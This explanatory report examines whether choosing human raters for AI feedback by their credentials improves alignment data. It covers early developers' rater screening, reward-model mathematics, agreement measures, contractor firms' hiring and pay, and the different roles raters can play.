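# Does choosing human raters by their credentials improve the feedback used to align AI models?

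## How human ratings train a model, and what selecting raters by credential means

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human judgement. They pay people to pick the better of two answers from a model, correct its mistakes, and write good answers for it to imitate. Researchers call these people annotators, labelers or raters. Each rater sees only a tiny part of what a model writes, but training on their judgements affects the answers that a very large number of people later receive.

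Many developers now want raters with credentials, which are formal markers of standing such as a degree, a university's name, a professional licence or a past employer. Credential-based selection means admitting, ranking or paying raters by those markers rather than by how well they rate. This may improve the feedback, or it may mainly shrink the pool of people who give it.

Raters chosen by credential are expensive. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. A job board's running count, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, puts the median for all such work, including specialist work, at $50 an hour in early December. At the top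 advertised rate, an attorney costs eight times that median. These are advertised rates, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) cautions that listings do not show how common the specialist assignments are. Pay is also a poor guide to who is doing the work. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found a median of $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another.

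### From human judgements to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word of web pages and other text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use records of human preference to close this gap because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

In the best-documented example of this process, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They chose the contractors by testing how well people spotted harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups.

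The work began with demonstration data, which are answers that people write for the model to copy. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors. Training adjusts the model to make the contractor's answer to each prompt more probable, so the model is also trained to reproduce any mistakes in that answer.

The researchers next collected preference data, records of which answer a rater judged better. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that this kind of data is attractive because people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers used this data to train a reward model, a second model that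 outputs only a number predicting how much raters would approve of an answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is named after its last stage. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for this stage had no human labels.

The effect was large enough that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also said that the preferences the model learned came mostly from their contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

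### One comparison, followed through

In an invented example, a user who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Answer A is a warm, brief assurance that ibuprofen is safe for almost everyone. Answer B is a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken several common blood-pressure drugs, with advice to ask a pharmacist first. The rater picks B. The dataset stores the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, but usually not the reason for it.

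Suppose the half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. To turn those scores into a prediction about the rater, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In words: every answer has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the two strengths added together. The reward model's score is the logarithm of that strength. Writing *a* for A's score and *b* for B's:

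P(B beats A) = e^b / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b))

Here *a* − *b* is 0.8 and e^0.8 is about 2.23, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers B is 1/(1 + 2.23), or 31%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 31%, because the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

The rater preferred B, to which the reward model had assigned a probability of only 0.31. Training measures this error as a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice, which here is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. It then adjusts the reward model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. If A's score drops to 0.6 and B's rises to 1.0, the predicted chance of B becomes 60% and the loss falls to 0.51. The size of the adjustment is proportional to one minus the predicted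 probability of the rater's choice, which is 0.69 here and would have been 0.31 if the rater had picked A. Choices that the reward model rated as unlikely therefore change it more, whether the rater was right or wrong.

The new parameters also change the score of every other answer. Answers that mention drug interactions may now score higher, or longer answers may, or ones that mention pharmacists. A single comparison cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Thousands of comparisons can do so better, but as Lambert notes, the reward model still compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's own culture and psychology into one number.

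In the reinforcement stage, the language model answers many prompts, including other questions about medicines, and gradually shifts towards answers like B. A penalty keeps it close to the version trained by imitation, which limits how far it can exploit flaws in the score. If the rater had picked A, the same steps would have made the model more reassuring, because the training calculations don't check the rater's choice against pharmacology.

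Ouyang and colleagues tested how much it matters which rater makes a choice. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out, so swapping one contractor for another made a small difference. All five groups came through the same hiring process, though, so the test doesn't show what would happen with raters from a quite different population.

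Developers have changed parts of this process since 2022. Models now write most demonstration data themselves, and Lambert says human writers are still needed for tasks that are new to the models, such as those in healthcare and law. In mathematics, a program can build preference pairs by checking which solution is correct. People still assess ordinary conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that humans were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. But much of the remaining human work is in professional fields, which partly explains why developers ask for professionals.

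### What "expert" can mean

The AI training industry uses the word "expert" loosely. AITraining.jobs' *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert at Weekday, $50–$60/hr* includes an opening for a "General AfterQuery Expert (Data Annotator)". AfterQuery is the platform that is hiring, so the title names no field of expertise. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* lists a "College Software Engineering Expert" job at $50 an hour, which is the median for all AI training work.

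Even when used carefully, the term "expert rater" combines four separate things. The first is a credential, a fact about the rater's past that a recruiter can check on paper. The second is knowledge of the subject, which lets a rater see that answer A about ibuprofen is wrong. The third is skill at judging answers, which includes finding faults in fluent prose, weighing a small error against a clear explanation, and applying the developer's written guidelines instead of personal taste. The fourth is carefulness, which means reading both answers to the end, even on the two-hundredth item of the week. A physician may have the first two but skim the answers, while a pharmacy assistant with no degree may know this particular interaction well and always read both answers in full.

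Some research teams build their hiring around these distinctions. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of expert-level test tasks for AI models, recruited mainly from top-tier universities and experienced industry practitioners. Each candidate then took a subject exam and did a trial piece of the real work, which a senior colleague reviewed. The team dropped people whose work was weak or inconsistent. These steps filter for each of the four in order, and the later steps are worth paying for only if some people with excellent credentials fail them. The Russian-language evaluation project behind *Eye of Judgement* (2025) likewise listed education, professional experience and familiarity with language models as separate requirements, then trained its recruits on sample texts, including some that were hard to score.

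Other work uses one of the four in place of the rest. *KRISTEVA* (2025), a test of how well models read literature closely, defines domain expertise as the competence of a graduate student at a major research institution. That is a reasonable working standard, and the paper acknowledges its limits, citing earlier researchers' view that people at this level do not yet match established specialists. But the definition describes ability in terms of a stage of education and a kind of university.

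Whether subject knowledge helps depends on the task. The survey *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which examines how language-technology papers describe their annotators, has a category for work that needs no specialised knowledge, such as rating fluency or choosing between two texts on everyday matters. Raters with doctorates might still be more careful at such work, but their specialised knowledge doesn't help them do it.

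### Kinds of credential filter

Credentials differ as much as the qualities they are supposed to indicate, and a finding about one does not carry over to another.

- A requirement of any degree admits the historian and the chemist alike. It shows that someone finished a long course of study, and it is silent on whether the course had anything to do with the questions.
- A degree in the subject is closer to the work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an openly published set of preference data, used this filter for science and mathematics. For code it asked for work experience in software engineering, and for other languages it asked for fluency, which is an ability and needs no certificate.
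- A prestigious university's name records success in a competition for admission, often at the age of eighteen. Used alone, it passes a philosophy graduate of a famous university to judge chemistry and turns away a chemist from an obscure one.
- A professional licence shows that a regulator accepted someone as fit to practise. The civil rights attorney of the $400 listing needs one to appear in court. Licensing bodies test for practice, however, and marking a chatbot's answers is a different job.
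- A platform's internal tier, such as "expert" or "specialist", is whatever the platform makes it. If it rests on a CV, it is a credential at second hand. If it rests on scores from earlier tasks, it is selection by performance under another name.

### Agreement between raters

Since most preference judgements can't be checked against a known correct answer, developers often assess raters by inter-rater agreement, which is how often two or more people give the same judgement on the same item. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes the usual measures. The simplest is the percentage of items on which raters agree, but it overstates their reliability because people who favour the same label will often agree by chance.

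Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or faulty. Each calls 90 acceptable, and their labels match on 88. If they had labeled at random in those proportions, both would have said "acceptable" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "faulty" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each rater had called half the answers faulty, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88 matches would give a kappa of 0.76. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

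Two other measures are common. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, missing ratings and graded scales. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or noise. Some versions of the ICC describe a single rater, and others describe the average of several raters. The average is steadier, so its ICC is higher, and readers need to know which version a study used.

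None of these measures accuracy. Two raters who both prefer the reassuring ibuprofen answer and make the same mistake on every similar question have a kappa of 1. James argues that agreement shows consistency, but not whether raters are measuring the right thing, and that groups of similar experts may agree closely while amplifying biases they share. Hiring more similar raters does not reduce these shared errors.

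A team can also raise agreement by choosing which ratings to keep. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series, had up to five people rate each answer and kept the three ratings that agreed most. Its vendor also removed annotators whom it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. After these and other checks, kappa for helpfulness reached 0.706, in a weighted form that gives partial credit for near misses. Such filtering surely removes careless work, but it would also remove a pharmacist's rating if the pharmacist were the only one of five raters who liked answer A.

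The InstructGPT figures show why agreement alone is weak evidence of rater quality. Contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, who had not been screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. If each of two options wins half the time, those rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. The unscreened raters may have been better, or they may have shared some simple habit, such as favouring the longer answer, that the screened raters had less of.

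## How companies recruit raters and check their credentials

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each published a description of how they chose the people who rated their models. By their accounts, none required a degree, and all three picked raters mainly by looking at samples of their work. Companies later began asking for master's degrees, doctorates and degrees from prestigious universities. Outsiders know about that change mostly from job listings, advertising and journalism, because developers had by then largely stopped describing their raters in technical papers.

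### What the first developers tested

OpenAI screened candidate raters for InstructGPT in four ways. Candidates flagged prompts and answers that were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often these flags and rankings matched their own. Candidates also answered a few delicate prompts themselves, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. OpenAI asked about this ability because it wanted a team that could recognise such speech for many groups but could not legally hire by demographic characteristics. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels and an average writing score of 6 out of 7, but these were soft limits, and they made the final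 choice by judgement from anonymised records.

The criteria did not include a degree, but most of the people who passed seem to have had one. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 17 had at least an undergraduate degree, including seven with a master's, and none had a doctorate. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each. The survey covered only people OpenAI had hired, so it can't show whether the test favoured graduates or whether mostly graduates applied.

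Anthropic's researchers chose raters by the quality of their conversations with the model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how they found workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and on the freelance site Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers had to be in the United States and "master-qualified", a status Amazon gives to people with a good record on the site. The researchers had also tried the site's general and international workers and thought their data was much worse, based only on spot-checks. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's dialogues and kept working with those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They checked writing because it was easier to assess than choices, and they guessed that people who wrote well would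 also be good at judging which answer was more helpful.

When Anthropic's researchers did check the choices, the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers called this poor compared with similar projects. It suggests that good writers don't necessarily share a developer's judgement, but it doesn't show that their judgement was bad, because Anthropic had told them to use their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful. The workers were more clearly weak on factual accuracy, because they often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking. Anthropic had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

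Meta had the most formal procedure. Its researchers describe four tests in *Llama 2* (2023):

- A timed test of 50 minutes covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first part to go on to the others.
- A set of 42 questions covered sensitive topics and the ranking of answers, and included two written answers. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing.
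- In a set of 31 questions, candidates graded and ranked model answers that Meta's own team had already judged. They passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26.
- Candidates wrote answers to at least six of 18 prompts, and Meta's staff graded each one by hand. The pass mark was an average above 4.

Someone could pass all four tests without a degree, and anyone who disagreed with Meta's team on five of the 31 questions would fail, even a professor. Chalkidis (2025), who surveyed developers' documents in *Decoding Alignment*, thinks the tests were for the people who wrote demonstration data and finds it unclear whether those who supplied preference data also took them. Meta's researchers introduce the tests as a way to choose annotators for "our different data collection tasks", which suggests that both groups took them.

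Some early developers did consider education when choosing raters. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists a "qualified level of education" and excellent English among the things developers expect of raters, and gives DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow as an example. Trial tasks were still in use in 2024, when the consortium behind *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, used them to choose its outside annotators. The tasks included correcting the grammar, spelling and style of flawed model answers. The consortium gave its outside annotators only neutral prompts, such as factual questions and questions about administration.

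Tests like OpenAI's and Meta's select raters who agree with the developer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this suits only one of three purposes a developer might have. A developer that wants raters to extend its own judgement to cases its staff have no time to decide should choose people who decide as the staff would. One that wants evidence about facts should choose people who know the facts, and one that wants raters to speak for the public needs a random or representative sample. Coyne finds that developers often state their reasons only partly or not at all. When the purpose is evidence, an agreement test penalises candidates who spot a researcher's mistake. Asking for a relevant degree makes more sense there, especially in fields that the developer's staff don't know.

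### Why developers turned to specialists

Anthropic used ordinary workers in 2022 because its researchers thought human feedback was most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to express but hard to turn into rules. They therefore looked for tasks that were "as intuitive and familiar as possible". The same reasoning now supports hiring specialists for much of the work. Checking a dose for a patient with kidney disease, for example, is neither intuitive nor familiar to most people, and a rater who can't do it will tend to reward whichever answer sounds more confident or reads better.

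Google had this problem with Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini models. In a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023), six contract workers said they had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. They also had to apply convoluted instructions under deadlines, so lack of expertise may not have been the only source of error, but more time alone would not have qualified all of them to judge a prescription.

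Hornstein and Weinberg reported in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that AI companies' demand for data had raised sales at firms that contract with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. Mercor, one of those firms, tells prospective workers in its *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* that AI labs are "spending billions" to work with experts. This spending shows that developers think experts are worth the money, and they may well have private measurements that support this, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the credential. Credentials are easy to sell even where they reveal little, because a client who can't judge a set of legal ratings can still see which law schools the raters attended.

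### Google's super raters

The best-documented credentialed raters work on Google's products. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, divides its raters into generalists and "super raters", and hired the first 25 super raters in 2023. One of them was Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade and had answered a recruiter looking for teachers. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that his background felt relevant to him because he often graded and rewrote a model's answers. A colleague with a doctorate told The Christian Science Monitor that the work was like marking a high-school paper that the student had plagiarised from the internet.

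The fullest account is Varsha Bansal's investigation for the Guardian, which Casilli (2025) reprinted in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Bansal spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic workers, who said that most early recruits were teachers and that others were writers, people with master's degrees in fine arts, and a few specialists such as physics PhDs. It is unclear whether super raters needed a graduate degree. Wired, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that they "had to have either a master's or a PhD", but Fraizer writes only that they usually had one.

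GlobalLogic's generalist raters started at $16 an hour in 2025. Super raters started at $21, according to Bansal's sources, or earned $20 or more, according to Fraizer. Fraizer adds that super raters did the same kind of work as generalists and were paid more because of their degrees. If so, GlobalLogic was paying about 25% to 30% more for the credential alone.

Estimates of the number of super raters conflict. Workers told Bansal that the team of super raters grew to almost 2,000. In the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, raters counted about 1,800 generalists and super raters together. Bansal's sources put the combined workforce at roughly 1,500 after layoffs in 2025.

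GlobalLogic did not reliably match questions to raters' expertise. One super rater told Bansal that he received several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle. He had recently had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects of which he said he had "no knowledge". Rebecca Jackson-Artis, an experienced writer, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Raters could skip prompts outside their expertise until December 2024, when Google told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest, Bansal writes, citing TechCrunch. One rater also had her time per task cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each.

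GlobalLogic also had raters settle their disagreements in meetings. One worker said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told Bansal that people with more cultural capital may sway such groups. A highly educated rater could therefore win an argument about a subject they know nothing about, and the final ratings would match even though the raters had disagreed.

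Accounts differ on how much any of this affected Google's models. Google told Bansal that the ratings are one of many data points for measuring its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", but Fraizer describes workers drafting instructions used to train Google's products. Wired saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters to train an AI system that could rate answers automatically. If so, that system would reproduce the raters' habits, good and bad, after their contracts ended.

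Elon Musk's company xAI made the same change more abruptly. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had laid off about 500 generalist "AI tutors", its term for raters, and planned to increase the number of specialist tutors tenfold.

### Companies that sell expert work

Other developers get specialists through companies that recruit them by the thousand. Scale AI's *The human experts behind frontier AI* advertises "alumni of every Ivy League school, plus Stanford, MIT, and beyond", with expertise in more than 370 fields. This is advertising rather than a hiring rule. Scale also claims to have "millions of experts", and its statement about the Ivy League would be true even if only one of them had graduated from each school. Clients can't tell from the list how many of these alumni would work on their project, or whether they rate answers any better than Scale's other raters.

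Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023, screens some applicants by university in one of its job listings. The listing, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials for "a leading AI lab". Applicants must either be studying for a master's or have recently finished one, or have two or three years of relevant experience and a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution". Mercor does not say which institutions count. Read literally, the rule admits someone in the first month of a master's course at any university but excludes someone with three years of relevant work and only a bachelor's degree from an unknown college. The university's name is presumably used as a rough sign of general ability, not of knowledge of a field, because the job is for a generalist.

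Besides checking CVs, Mercor gives applicants a three-minute interview with an AI that assesses their research and reasoning, followed by a short paid assessment. These steps may well remove weak candidates with impressive degrees, but they can't identify strong candidates who didn't apply because of the university rule.

Mercor's specialist listings specify a field. According to AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, Mercor offers a geophysicist with mineral exploration experience $80 to $90 an hour to review real survey data and design tests for models. That is about 55% more than the generalist earns.

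| Work | Stated requirement | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalLogic generalist rater | None reported | From $16 (2025) | Fraizer |
| GlobalLogic super rater | Master's or doctorate, at least usually | $20 or more (2025) | Fraizer |
| Mercor generalist | Master's study, or experience and a "prestigious" bachelor's | $50–60 | Mercor |
| Mercor geophysicist | Background in mineral exploration | $80–90 (December 2026) | AITraining.jobs |
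| Surge AI roles in law, medicine and finance | Varies by role | $300 median (December 2026) | AITraining.jobs |

These rates are for contract work, often part-time. In August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story. That averages about $133 each a day, or two to three hours' work at the generalist rate, which fits the 10 to 20 hours a week in the listing. Not all of the contractors are there because of degrees. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) mentions cooks as well as lawyers, doctors and osteopaths. A cook's expertise comes from practice, so a recruiter would do better to ask cooks about their work experience than about their degrees.

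Surge AI, the highest payer in the table, presents itself as a company that cares about results. Its founder, Edwin Chen, argues that a company has to measure the quality of its data rather than assume it. The notes to his interview in Lenny's Newsletter, *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*, credit "obsessing over quality" for annual revenue of more than $1 billion with fewer than 100 employees. They also call the company's product "elite data". The two claims are compatible, because a company can recruit elite professionals and then keep only those whose work measures up. But revenue doesn't show how much the raters' professional standing adds. To judge that, clients would need to see quality measurements for raters with and without it.

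Handshake began as a careers network for students and graduates, so it already had access to credentialed people when it entered the business. Such a firm may recruit through universities partly because it is convenient. Location also limits who can apply across the industry. On 5 December 2026, only 18% of the 4,968 open roles that AITraining.jobs counted accepted applicants worldwide.

Some research teams require degrees for tasks even less related to the degree. *D2VBench* (2026) is a set of everyday value dilemmas for testing language models. Its annotators needed a master's degree or higher, preferably in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language) or a related field. The team verified each person's background, then set a closed-book theory exam with a pass mark of 85 out of 100. Candidates also labeled 50 trial items and had to reach a kappa above 0.75 against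 a reference set of labels. After training, they took a similar practical exam.

The trial items check whether a person can apply the team's scheme. The degree requirement is harder to justify, because a qualification in language technology doesn't make someone a better judge of, for example, whether to report a struggling neighbour. The team also asked for familiarity with diverse value systems and no obvious value biases, but a master's degree isn't evidence of either. On contested questions, the kappa requirement narrows the group further, because people who weigh the values differently from the reference labels will tend to fail.

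### Whether the expert did the work

A company that checks an applicant's diploma still has to find out whether that person did the work, and did it themselves. The best-known case of this going wrong is Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which helped train Google's AI systems. Scale meant to staff it with authorities in relevant fields, but internal documents that Inc. obtained describe contributors flooding it with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, as Futurism recounts. The documents mention gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Many of the people responsible still got paid. Scale disputed Inc.'s story and said that it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything went to customers.

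The leaked documents are good evidence that an "expert" label on a project did not guarantee expert work. They are weaker evidence about Google's models, because they don't show how much of the spam got through. Incorrect information in fluent prose can do more harm than gibberish, because it is much harder to spot and a reviewer needs the very knowledge the client was paying for to catch it.

When a rater pastes in text from a chatbot, the developer pays for a specialist's reasoning but gets another model's, including its mistakes, and the dataset records it as human expertise. Raters who consult the same chatbot will also tend to share its errors, which checks on agreement can't detect. Verifying a rater's degree doesn't prevent this, since a qualified physician in a hurry can paste text too.

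Some raters are not the people whose credentials the company checked. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including accounts that sellers said were for Outlier, a Scale AI platform. When someone buys or rents an account, the degree, country and native language on file describe the seller. The data get worse if the buyer is less competent. Even when the buyer is just as competent and the ratings may be good, any analysis that uses the file to compare graduates with others, or Germans with Kenyans, will be wrong. AlgorithmWatch also noted that the offers could be scams, so the number of advertisements is a poor measure of how many accounts changed hands.

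Platforms respond with further checks. Scale's workers described to the Guardian repeated, unpaid AI interviews to qualify for certain assignments, and software that could take screenshots of the websites they visited while working. A source at Scale said in the Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* that the software was meant to ensure accurate pay, not to "actively monitor" workers. An interview tests a person's ability on one day, which is better evidence than a CV, but neither shows who later does the work.

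### What developers and researchers disclose

Outsiders could judge all this better if developers reported who their raters were, but most have stopped doing so. Chalkidis checked the public documents of six model families from five companies for answers to ten questions, including how the company hired, selected and prepared its raters. Nearly all the answers came from the early papers. He found nothing further on hiring, selecting or preparing raters in the documents for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later models, or in those for Llama 3 and Llama 4. The documents for Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma had never covered the subject.

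Two companies disclosed a little more information. Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data work on Gemini, but gave no details of screening. Anthropic wrote in its Claude 3 document that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, and listed what those workers do. Readers cannot tell from either statement whether a given rater was a doctor or a student. Developers therefore published the least about their raters in the same period that they moved towards credentials, and nobody outside the companies can compare a model's behaviour with the qualifications of the people who rated it.

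Academic papers are more open, though not about everything. *Who Annotates in NLP?* examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers that appeared at language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. A language model extracted the details after matching a set of carefully settled reference answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human readers matched each other. Authors reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks and some indication of their expertise for 86.5%. They reported language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%.

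So a reader can usually learn that a paper used "experts" or "students", but seldom whether those people spoke the language well or had practised the task. Even the figure for expertise is probably too high. Human readers agreed less on expertise than on some other categories, because authors often described their annotators vaguely. The researchers also searched for papers by keywords such as "human evaluation", which probably favoured papers whose authors take annotation seriously.

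Reporting improved steadily until 2021. In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotators, but improvement then slowed. Authors who use human judgements to evaluate a model still report less than authors who build a dataset, and more often leave out recruitment, pay, training and quality control.

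## What counts as better feedback

A developer can't tell whether physicians or law graduates give better feedback until it has decided what the feedback is for. Coyne identifies three possible purposes, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. The purpose affects who should do the rating, how the developer should check the work, and how it should combine votes when raters disagree.

### Three roles for a rater

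In extension, raters stand in for the developer's staff, so a good rating is the one the staff would have given. The developer should check raters against answers that staff have already labeled and drop those who disagree too often. A majority vote is usually enough to settle disagreements, because the target is a single view and the developer can treat dissent as noise. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters agreed 77% of the time. Staff can overrule any rating they think is wrong.

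Raters in the evidence role know something the developer doesn't, so the developer has a reason to change its mind when they disagree with it. Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes or prefers.

The case for choosing raters by their credentials is strongest on questions of fact, although first-hand experience counts too. Agreement between raters is a useful check on factual judgments, but it doesn't catch errors they share. Coyne thinks a majority vote is defensible for facts because of Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to groups whose members judge independently. If five such raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 32%. Adding raters who don't know the subject can therefore make the feedback worse.

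Collecting evidence about a community's views is like running an opinion poll. The developer needs raters who together resemble the population, or who are unusually good at sensing what others think, and a degree shows neither. Low agreement between raters doesn't mean they did bad work, because the public may be divided, and the developer should record the split. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If the developer keeps every vote, the best-fitting score gap under the Bradley–Terry formula is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If it keeps only the majority's choice, training keeps widening the gap, as though everyone had preferred A.

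In the authority role, raters decide what the model should do. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decision gives the developer a reason to act even when the developer thinks the decision is wrong. A single paid rater doesn't have that authority. A group might have it if the developer chose its members at random, or so that they represented the population, and agreed to respect their decisions. Testing members for agreement with staff, or with one another, would undermine that authority. Majority rule is a natural starting point, but how much protection a minority deserves is a question of fairness. A degree requirement seriously weakens the group's authority, because a panel of graduates can't claim to represent people who didn't go to university.

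An earlier scheme, from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), had only two categories: prescriptive work, in which raters apply one belief written into the guidelines, and descriptive work, which surveys the raters' own beliefs. Extension is prescriptive and a poll is descriptive. Coyne's scheme adds questions whose answers depend on neither the guidelines nor the raters' beliefs, and these are the ones a developer might need an expert to answer.

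### One answer about a vaccine

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about the side effects of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The answer lists a sore arm, fever and a rash, adds that the vaccine can in rare cases cause a "febrile seizure", and ends by saying that only irresponsible parents hesitate. One rater might give it four out of five for its medical content, and another might give it two for lecturing the parent. Both scores are defensible, but averaging them to three would hide what each rater was judging.

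The judgement has a factual part (whether the side effects are right), a practical part (whether a parent without medical training can understand and use the answer) and a value part (whether it is acceptable to talk to a parent like this). The question each part raises depends on which of the three roles applies.

| Role | Accuracy (factual) | Clarity (practical) | Tone (value) |
|---|---|---|---|
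| Extension | Would the company's staff call it accurate? | Would staff find it clear? | Does it fit the company's style? |
| Evidence | Do people who know about vaccines find errors? | Do parents understand it? | How many people find it acceptable? |
| Authority | Does a public panel vote that it is accurate? | How plain does a panel say answers must be? | Which tone does a panel require? |

Evidence is the only sensible standard for judging feedback on accuracy. On questions about vaccines, for example, an AI company's staff usually have no special knowledge, and public opinion doesn't change what a vaccine does. Paediatricians, pharmacists and vaccination nurses would all be suitable raters, and asking for a relevant qualification helps to find them.

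Judging clarity also requires evidence, in this case from ordinary readers. A developer could show parents the answer and ask what they would do if their child had a seizure after the injection. A paediatrician is badly placed to predict what they would say, because she already knows the word "febrile". Her medical training qualifies her to judge accuracy, but it may make it harder for her to notice what parents would misunderstand.

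Tone is harder because people can disagree about who should decide it. Coyne would let a company choose between an excited and a neutral voice, consult community standards about offensiveness, and let a representative group decide how to handle political controversies. The lecture to the parent is partly a matter of style, but how hard a chatbot should press people to vaccinate is also a public controversy. A doctor may know which tone persuades parents, and that is useful evidence, but it doesn't give the doctor a special right to decide how much persuasion is acceptable.

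The parts also overlap. Whether the vaccine can cause a seizure is a factual question, but whether to mention such a rare effect to a nervous parent depends partly on values. Coyne recognises a similar difficulty in deciding whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The question has a correct answer, but he recommends giving raters authority there because he thinks the decision to refuse needs democratic input. A panel could then vote for a model that withholds the correct answer, so sending each part to the right people doesn't remove every conflict between the parts.

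### What a single preference contains

Most preference data don't separate these parts. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven preference datasets after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. They used software to find recurring differences between paired answers, then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length. On LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. A single vote can therefore reflect a view about safety, a taste in layout, or both. These effects are correlations, but a reward model can still learn from them.

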